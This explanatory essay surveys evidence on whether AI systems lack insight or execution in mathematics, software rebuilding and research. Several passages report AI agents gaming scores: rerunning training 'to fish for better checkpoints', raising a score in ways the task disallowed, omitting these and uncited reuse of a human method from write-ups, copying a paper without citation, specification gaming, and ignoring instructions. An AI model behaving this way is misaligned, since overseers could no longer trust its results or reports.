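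According to the analysis, the bottleneck was the seventh step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the final calculation. Only the successful attempt found that step in full, but this was also true of the third and fifth steps, which more of the other attempts had partly worked out. Multiplying the rates at which the attempts fully found each step gives a chance of about one in 93,000 of finding all seven, so the steps can't have been independent. Perhaps finding the third step, which reveals what kind of objects the problem is about, made the later ones much easier. The analysis also lists assembly as a cause of failure, because several attempts had many of the right ideas but failed to turn them into a correct computation.

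### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, requires proofs, so it avoids the weakness of numerical answers. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares their results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team.

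| Problem | Chen's rating | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 4 | 15 | Working through many cases | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | A long geometrical calculation | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Doing the obvious thing | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Not solved |

The models solved every problem rated 25 or lower and failed at 50, and the contest had no problems rated in between. Google's earlier model had already solved a problem rated 30, so the five successes were mostly evidence of reliability. Each model could submit only once, and its proofs had no gaps.

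Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but Epoch AI thinks it may be the most interesting. It involves covering a triangle of points with straight lines. Above a certain size, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs checking. Chen's solution covers this reduction in a sentence, while the models took paragraphs of algebra, replacing a spatial insight with more execution.

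Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The minimum is far lower than the obvious answer of 4,048, and neither model found it. Both seem to have missed an idea, but the problem also needs a long proof, so it doesn't test insight alone. Highly rated problems also don't always require an insightful solution. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved an Olympiad problem rated 40 by a low-level analysis of one case after another.

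### First Proof

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research, held a second round in 2026. Ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that four systems worked without human help and that 30 specialists judged their proofs. The best system, from ETH Zurich, used several chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers, and solved six problems. Three of the ten problems were not solved by any system.

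Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, looked into those three failures. In some cases the systems seemed to lack one more critical, unexpected idea that the human solution had used to close the last gap. In others they had a sound overall plan but left parts of the proof unfinished. Both kinds of difficulty appeared among the three problems, although this was only a preliminary look by a member of one of the competing teams.

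Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, but she wasn't sure they were harder than the others. On one of the solved problems, several systems adapted the solution to a similar problem from an earlier paper, in places copying the paper's phrases line by line without citing it. This again fits the view that an idea is easy for a model when it is already in print. The systems had to be publicly available in the spring of 2026, so the scores are well out of date.

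### Long proofs and short ideas

Results from the following months make it hard to maintain that AI systems simply lack insight. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release there was a version with 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

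The shorter version has less than half a percent of the longer one's lines, but it doesn't contain two hundred times less insight. The number of lines depends on how finely the writer breaks up each argument and how much known mathematics the writer must rebuild first. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a proof may rely on standard results that Lean's library lacks, and that recreating them can take more work than the new argument itself. Writing seventeen million correct lines is an enormous feat of execution, but a perfect checker is available at every step, so errors don't have to compound.

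A very short result can also go undiscovered for decades. In July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he found with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials can be reversed by other polynomials if it satisfies a simple condition on its derivatives. One map that meets the condition but can't be reversed in that way is enough to refute it. The length of the result doesn't show how hard it was to find, or whether the search took an idea or a great many trials.

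Human guidance also matters. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge describing how he steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because a professional mathematician supplied some of the direction, the proof is weak evidence about whether Claude could have found the whole plan alone.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a cleaner case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must decide whether a list of conditions can all hold together. Each condition involves three statements, as in "A is true, B is false, or C is true", and holds if at least one of its parts does. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted this in October 2026. In *A 2^o(n)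 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

The hard part here was the plan, an algorithm faster than the field had thought possible, and no person supplied it, so it would be odd to call finding it mere execution. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Once specialists knew the approach, they could quickly improve on it, much as people in the matchstick experiment sped up after their first success.

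### New ideas and new combinations

A sceptic could reply that the systems are only combining known techniques. The unit distance conjecture is a good case for examining this objection, because mathematicians have commented on both sides. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the conjecture.

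Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, isn't easily impressed by announcements that AI has solved one. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two other problems, which were famous and had a long record of partial results. They consider the AI solutions to these three a watershed.

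Yet Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes the state of the field in July 2026, says that even the most impressive AI contributions until then had applied known techniques. No system had built a new theory to solve a problem. Both judgements can be right. If specialists tried for 80 years and missed a combination of existing tools, seeing it was an insight by any human standard. Most human mathematics also combines existing tools. For a model that has read nearly everything and can keep trying combinations, the same step may be much closer to routine.

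Epoch AI made its judgement before the refutation in October and the proof in November, so it doesn't settle whether either result needed new theory. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method.

When Epoch AI started a collection of unsolved problems in January 2026, it listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the list included a person supplying the conceptual part, a forgotten result that already contained most of the solution, and a month-long supercomputer search. Epoch AI explicitly accepted solutions that adapted known results in new ways. It also asked mathematicians how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving each problem. Their guesses ranged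 from a few weeks to ten years, and they stressed that the guesses might be no better than noise. Nobody can time a person on a problem that no person has solved, so human completion time is least reliable for tasks that depend most on an unknown idea.

### Successes without a failure rate

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A company that tries a thousand problems and solves ten can publish only the ten. Readers then learn that its system can sometimes find the necessary ideas, but not how often, at what cost, or what went wrong on the other 990.

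In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The most in any earlier year was four. The ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI systems solved, so selecting easy successes could not have inflated the count. The analysis also found no sign that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. They made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

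Still, the count is out of the number of problems, not the number of attempts. A system with a 1% chance of finding an idea on each try has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300 tries, and one success is enough if a computer can check the proof. Systems may have attempted some of the 68 unresolved problems thousands of times and never been given others.

Tests with a fixed list and a fixed budget have much lower success rates. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with up to $300 to spend. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four systems resolved none. This is consistent with the count of 32 in 100, because Bloom picked the most difficult and interesting problems that remained after AI systems had already solved some of the others, and $300 is little compared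 with what a company might spend on a famous conjecture. The proofs also had to be in Lean, so a system could find the right idea and still run out of money before formalising it.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using calculus. They accepted only conjectures that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed unclear questions and problems that were already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would resolve about 54 of them, but it resolved nine.

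Its estimates were far too high but somewhat informative. It resolved 24% of the problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the rest. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It would show that a conjecture followed from some simpler statement, but could not prove that statement. One problem it had given a 90% chance depended on a set of inequalities that it never proved. In such cases it had largely finished the routine part of the argument but still lacked the step that needed an idea.

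Five of the nine successes came from two arguments, one that settled two conjectures and another that settled three. Once an idea worked, the model could apply it to related problems, but it never found a working idea for most of the 87.

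## Long projects with a known target compared with research that needs a new method

Projects that take people weeks vary a lot in how clearly the goal is defined. A mathematician working on a conjecture knows exactly what to prove, and an engineer rebuilding an existing program knows exactly what the new version has to do. A researcher with an open question may have to decide what would count as an answer. AI agents have recently done much better at rebuilding programs than at this kind of research, and a lack of ideas is only one possible reason.

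### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI's 2026 benchmark *MirrorCode* requires an AI agent to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the original that it can run on any input but not open. It has no internet access. The 25 target programs include small command-line utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

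Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must print exactly what the original prints. The agent can run the visible tests at any time, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden, so it can't pass by storing a table of the expected answers. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if it passes every test.

Claude Opus 4.7 came very close to rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on a rarely used command for handling dates. Epoch AI reasonably calls these versions near-perfect, though strictly speaking the task remains unsolved.

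If one wrong line could ruin a 16,000-line program, a solver would need to average no more than about one mistake per 23,000 lines to have an even chance of success. An agent on MirrorCode can make mistakes far more often than that, because it can run the visible tests after each change and fix what is wrong, so only the mistakes that the tests miss can compound.

The gotree estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is roughly 80 to 680 working hours, whereas METR put the 50% time horizon of the slightly older Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the gotree estimate is a guess about one successful project. Different budgets may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI points out that many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. One run on a large MirrorCode program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

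In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) presented the benchmark's early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. METR funded the benchmark and helped develop it. It is still not fully solved. Epoch AI's leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and uses the other 15, each in two programming languages, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada. Models get three attempts at each version, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt.

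The targets are open-source programs, so their original code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had apparently memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it can't fully explain which programs the models could rebuild.

MirrorCode also requires more than execution, because the agent must design the structure of the whole program itself, while the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments were given a plan. But models have been trained on a great deal of code, so designing a command-line tool is probably much more routine for them than inventing a new algorithm. The agent can also run a working version of the program, which shows that a solution exists.

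### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether agents can come up with a method they have never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. He compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs), a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

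Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that a generous reading would give Sol 35%. The lower figure corrects for Sol's method making training much slower and for Sol raising its score in ways the task didn't allow. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

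The agents were aiming for a target score, but scores varied by chance between training runs. When they struggled to make progress, both agents in effect exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs, which made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

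Epoch AI then came close to running the test that Lorge and Solomon proposed for puzzles, in which the experimenter tells the solver the key idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but didn't acknowledge this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the paper's result.

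Models that knew the missing idea still didn't close the gap. Knowing it probably helped, since Owen and Bye believe that memory accounted for most of Astra's score, though Astra is also a stronger model than Sol. The rest of the gap must come from other problems, such as faulty code, poor tuning, or giving up too soon. With so few runs, it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Two unpublished research questions

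The agents in Epoch AI's test had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents questions with no automatic score. The questions came from two papers that the researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was built to handle.

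For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate allowance for GPUs, and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the one on data detection got a 1, both clear rejections.

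The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem that needed a human fix was a bug in the software running the agents. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

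The agents' early ideas were also reasonable. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five failure modes in the work that followed.

| Failure mode | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what makes good research | The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings |
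| Uncreative responses to flaws in the research | When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Failure to back out of dead ends | The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started again with a new approach |
| Poor awareness of time and money | Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it was told to get |

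Of these, only the uncreative responses look much like a missing insight, and the paper's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or got stuck on their first approach. Drift from instructions is closer to an execution problem, and it got worse as the work went on, like the errors in the running-total experiments. The other three are mostly problems of judgement.

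The agents abandoned individual ideas too quickly but stuck with the overall project for too long. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods but stopped after five hours, when the first method had shown some basic positive results. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that the signals it had been looking for didn't exist. The experiment may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report failure.

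An agent that rejects good ideas after weak tests can look like one that has few good ideas. Suppose a fifth of an agent's ideas would work, and it tries six of them. With a reliable test, it has a 74% chance of finding at least one that works. If its quick experiments detect only 30% of the good ideas, the chance drops to 31%. Someone who saw only the final papers might conclude that the agent's ideas were much worse than they were.

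Kirgis and colleagues reran the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and found most of the same failures, though Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused. It had already spent most of the money when it began to scale up a promising solution. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.

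Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

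Results from an even more open-ended task suggest something similar. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The study concludes that such agents now most need to improve at choosing questions that matter. However, AI reviewers are a weak measure of quality, and nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions.

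Models have improved since these studies, but judgement is probably still a problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Most research work is less ambitious than inventing a method or answering an open question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human help. The main figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

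| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |

The type of work affected the success rate more than its length did. In October, the success rate was 46% for tasks in the shorter band and 35% for those in the longer band, which take about twice as long. With a constant hazard rate, it would have been about 21% in the longer band. The gap between monitoring and serving code is 54 percentage points.

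Neither of those kinds of work obviously requires a rare insight. Monitoring a training run takes a person a long time partly because the run is long, much like watching an hour of video to answer an easy question. Code that serves models to users may be difficult because it has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. OpenAI's widest gap is therefore probably not between routine work and work that needs new ideas, and the categories are too broad to show how much of each they contain.

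Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure for serving code as a 75% failure rate. This overstates failure, because the 75% also includes tasks that an agent finishes after a person steps in. Such help is common. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour band needed at least one intervention. Agents also rarely did high-level planning.

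The increase since March is also an imperfect measure of how much the models improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to choose tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they started choosing harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' progress.

### What else differs between the projects

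Rebuilding a program and answering a research question differ in more than the need for new ideas. Research tasks with an automatic score help separate some of these differences, because agents have to find improvements themselves but can easily check whether a change helped.

In one such task, from Prime Intellect, agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting method needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The agents know that a better method exists but have to find it on their own. In another task, from Anthropic, agents look for better ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have beaten human experts both at optimising small language models and at this kind of supervision.

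So agents can improve on human research when they have a good way to score their results. But many of these gains may come from a series of modest changes. Prime Intellect reports that the winning improvements refine the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, for example by limiting the size of each update. An agent can find refinements like these by trying many variations, without a single large insight.

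Agents can also raise a score without doing the intended work. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable 5 as the state of the art both at a race to train an image classifier quickly and at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. MirrorCode guards against this behaviour by scoring each program in a separate environment without the original, so an agent can't just call the program it is meant to rebuild.

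The table compares these projects. Its rows also differ in which models took part, so it can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

| Project | Automatic score | Does the agent know what to build? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding gotree | Exact tests | Yes, it can run the original | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed |
| Small-model training and weak-to-strong supervision | Yes | No | Agents beat human experts |
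| Epoch AI's training method | Yes, but noisy | No | At best 15% of the human gain |
| The same task with the human method known | Yes, but noisy | Yes | Still below the human result |
| Two unpublished questions | None | No | Grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

MirrorCode's good checker probably explains much of the difference. A failed test shows that something is wrong and often roughly where. In the research projects, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human graders, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents still didn't fix the main problems. They gave minor complaints about as much weight as fatal ones and put too much trust in the one outside tool that had praised early drafts. The review tool's rejections are also hard to interpret, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

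Epoch AI's test also shows that a score isn't enough. A training experiment takes longer than a software test and its result is less certain, so an agent must decide whether a bad result means the idea is wrong, the code is faulty or the experiment was too small. When a MirrorCode test fails, the agent still knows that a working program is possible, because the original exists.

A clear specification helps for a similar reason. The original program determines everything the new one should do, but nobody can specify in advance exactly what makes a paper worth publishing. Vague goals don't explain why the research agents broke a page limit or ignored rules about how long to explore, though. Those instructions were clear, and the agents had acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run.

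Familiarity is harder to rule out. Training data includes a great deal of finished code and many finished papers, but papers rarely describe the weeks researchers spent on ideas that didn't work. Developers can also train models on coding tasks by running tests automatically, but research judgement is much harder to test that way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion post to Kirgis and colleagues' study, the researchers say they want to measure how quickly targeted training and better software around the models can overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgement. Rapid improvement would suggest that the agents had mainly lacked practice.

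The best evidence about judgement is Fable 5.1's attempt to build the human training method. Fable 5.1 already had a good idea but gave it up after negative experiments, much as Opus 4.8 dropped its early hypotheses. This doesn't prove that poor judgement was the original problem, because a mistake in Fable 5.1's code could have made a good idea look bad.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Removing MirrorCode's visible tests while keeping the original program would show how much the agents depend on easy checking. On the unpublished questions, researchers could give one agent the human authors' key idea and another only a rule to repeat any promising experiment on a larger dataset before rejecting it. If the idea helped much more than the rule, the agents had mainly lacked insight, but if the rule alone was enough, they had found a workable idea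 and rejected it.

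## Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Short tasks take less work to make and grade than long ones, so developers would like models to learn long tasks by practising short ones. Suppose a model has learned the engineer's database job from examples with 20 records and must now move 400. Each change is no harder than before, but the model must apply the same operation to record 350 as to record 3 and keep track of which records it has finished. It must also stay accurate when its context holds far more text than any training example did, possibly including its own mistakes, which can lead to more mistakes (self-conditioning). A model that does every short example perfectly can still fail at any of these.

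### Addition with more digits

Early experiments used arithmetic, because the number of digits measures a problem's length exactly. To add 728 and 596, you start with the rightmost column, where 8 + 6 is 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 9 + 1 is 12, so you write 2 and carry 1, and 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, which gives 1,324. Anyone who knows the method can add eighty-digit numbers, because every column needs the same operation and only the carry passes from one column to the next.

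Small transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) often learned something narrower. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a model trained on additions of up to seven digits failed on eight-digit ones. Another, trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers, couldn't add two-digit numbers, so the failures weren't limited to problems longer than those in training.

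Part of the difficulty is finding the right digits. A transformer needs to represent each digit's position, and if it was trained on short additions, it may never have used the eighth position. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) describes models that represent the distances between digits instead. After training on five-digit additions, they could add 20-digit numbers. Representing distances wasn't enough for multiplication, but adding just 50 examples with 35-digit numbers to the training set was. In *Position Coupling* (2024), digits in the same column share a position label, and models trained on additions of up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers.

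Success on short examples doesn't show whether a model has learned the general method. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) compared ten training runs on addition. All ten ended with almost no error on the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer problems varied widely.

### Practising a related task at greater length

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested whether a model could learn to handle long inputs from another task. Small models trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, did badly on longer numbers. Others also trained on two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring the carries, and marking where the carries occur. Many of these models could then add numbers well beyond 16 digits, although they had never seen a full addition that long.

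Long subtraction problems helped in the same way. Copying the first of two long numbers didn't help, which shows that long inputs alone aren't enough. The results were similar for rearranging text and finding routes through mazes.

The effect varied a lot with the model's random initialisation, and it was strongest when the longer task was at most about twice the length of the shorter one. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest length in any of the tasks. Addition also consists almost entirely of column sums and carries, so these models had practised both parts at full length and only had to combine them.

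### The same workflow with more steps

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with language models that use tools, in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*. Each task was a chain of simple operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At every step, the model saw all the tables made so far and two possible next actions. It had to choose an action and write the command for it. The tools did the calculations, so the model didn't need a new idea or a good memory.

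A small Qwen model trained on four-step workflows completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only five of the eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. A copy trained on 16-step workflows completed 17 of 20, so a model of that size can learn the longer task.

Compounding errors can't explain the whole drop. Nie and colleagues also tested single steps after restoring a correct state, so that no earlier mistake could matter. In 16-step workflows, the model trained on four steps chose the right action only about half the time on steps after the fourth. When they hid the contents of every table except the one the model needed, it chose correctly 98% of the time and completed 18 of 20 workflows.

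Hiding the other tables also shows the model which one matters. To separate the two effects, Nie and colleagues told the model the name of the relevant table in both displays. It completed seven of 20 workflows with all the tables visible and 19 with the others hidden. Adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step workflows barely changed the results, so the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main problem.

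Training on full-length tasks doesn't solve this problem if the display changes between training and testing. Three models were trained on 16-step workflows with the irrelevant tables hidden. Each completed all 50 tests in that format but none with every table visible. *The Horizon Gap* makes the related point that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in and the model's memory can all vary independently. The three trained models were small, though, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special training completed 16 of 20 long workflows with all the tables visible.

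### Chains of mathematics problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025), a study from the Chinese company Meituan, made long tasks by linking existing problems. In one example, the answer to a problem about a game is 809. The next problem is about a walk that takes four hours, but the prompt replaces the four with "the previous answer minus 805", so the model has to solve the first problem before the second. The original numbers don't change, so neither problem becomes harder.

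If linking the problems added no difficulty, a model's accuracy on a chain would be the product of its accuracies on the individual problems. The researchers tested 25 models, and most did much worse than this. The table shows some of the results. MATH500 is a set of competition-style problems, and AIME is an American contest for strong secondary-school students. The predictions in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying each model's average accuracy by itself.

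| Model and problems | One problem | Length of chain | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Length alone doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-235B came close to the prediction on the 2024 contest but got less than half of it on the 2025 one. Memorised answers may have helped with the older problems, since linking problems doesn't change their right answers. The researchers found that models sometimes solved the last problem after getting an earlier one wrong, even though the mistake should have given them the wrong number to work with. They suspect that the problems were in the training data.

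As chains got longer, ordinary mistakes in solving individual problems increased fastest. Mistakes in calculating the link between two problems also increased but stayed fairly rare. Models also often stopped before answering every problem. They spent too much of their reasoning on the first problems, and on more than half of the problems they never looked back at an earlier one. Accuracy on chains of unrelated problems also fell below the prediction, but by less, so carrying answers forward adds some difficulty.

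The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning, on either single problems or chains. They rewarded it only for the final answer.

| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, two linked | MATH500, single | MATH500, eight linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3% | 16.4% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 65.4% | 34.1% | 95.4% | 21.4% |
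| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 94.6% | 50.6% |

This is good evidence of short-to-long transfer. After training on chains of four problems, the model solved about half of the chains of eight, not far below the 64% expected from its accuracy on single problems. Training on single problems improved accuracy on those problems but not on long chains. The model trained on chains also used fewer tokens per problem and divided its reasoning more evenly among the problems.

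The benefit for single problems is less certain. On AIME 2024, training on chains of two beat training on single problems by 7.5 percentage points, or about two problems out of 30. Averaged over four sets of problems, the advantage was under two points, and training on chains of four did slightly worse than training on single problems.

### From school problems to competition problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, started with much easier material. They linked school word problems about wages and shopping, then trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on single problems, chains of two, and so on up to five. They describe performance on a chain with the formula

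s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that all answers through problem j are right, p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at problem j in a chain. If linking the problems added no difficulty, σ_j would be 1.

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems but 35.1% of pairs, which makes σ₂ about 0.51. An equal amount of training on single problems raised single-problem accuracy, p, to 86.8% but left σ₂ at about 0.49. After training on chains of up to five problems, p was 86.0% and σ₂ was 0.79. The model therefore learned something about linked problems from the chains that it didn't learn from single problems.

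The model still improved little on chains longer than those it was trained on. Its success rate rose from zero to 3.5% on chains of six problems and from zero to 2.2% on chains of eight. At 86% accuracy per problem, it should solve about 40% of chains of six if linking the problems adds no difficulty.

Lengthening the chains gradually was essential. At the start, the model solved only 3.6% of chains of five, so a model trained only on those would almost never earn a reward. In a simplified model of training, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if all training is at full length, but only polynomially if the length increases in stages. Others have adapted this approach to long agent tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes training with gradually longer time limits, while *Tev* (2026) rewards partial progress at each step, which made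 it possible to train on some tasks that were otherwise too hard.

The most surprising result is on competition problems, where accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. Ordinary training on single school problems raised it to 6.9%. School problems contain few of the ideas an AIME contestant needs, so the gain might mean that practice on long tasks also helps with problems that need insight.

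The evidence for this is weak. The advantage over ordinary training is about one problem in 30, and it didn't grow steadily, since accuracy was only 5.7% after the model had practised chains of three. On AIME 2025, the final scores were nearly equal, at 3.0% and 2.7%.

AIME problems also take many steps. Motwani and colleagues call them "implicit-horizon" tasks, meaning that they contain an unwritten chain of dependent steps. A model that sometimes has the right idea but usually makes a mistake in the algebra will score higher once it makes fewer mistakes. Telling both models the key idea would help show whether the improvement was of this kind. If the model trained on chains kept its advantage, it had become better at execution. Studies that train on easier problems and test on harder ones test the effect of difficulty more directly.

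### Why linked problems can help with single ones

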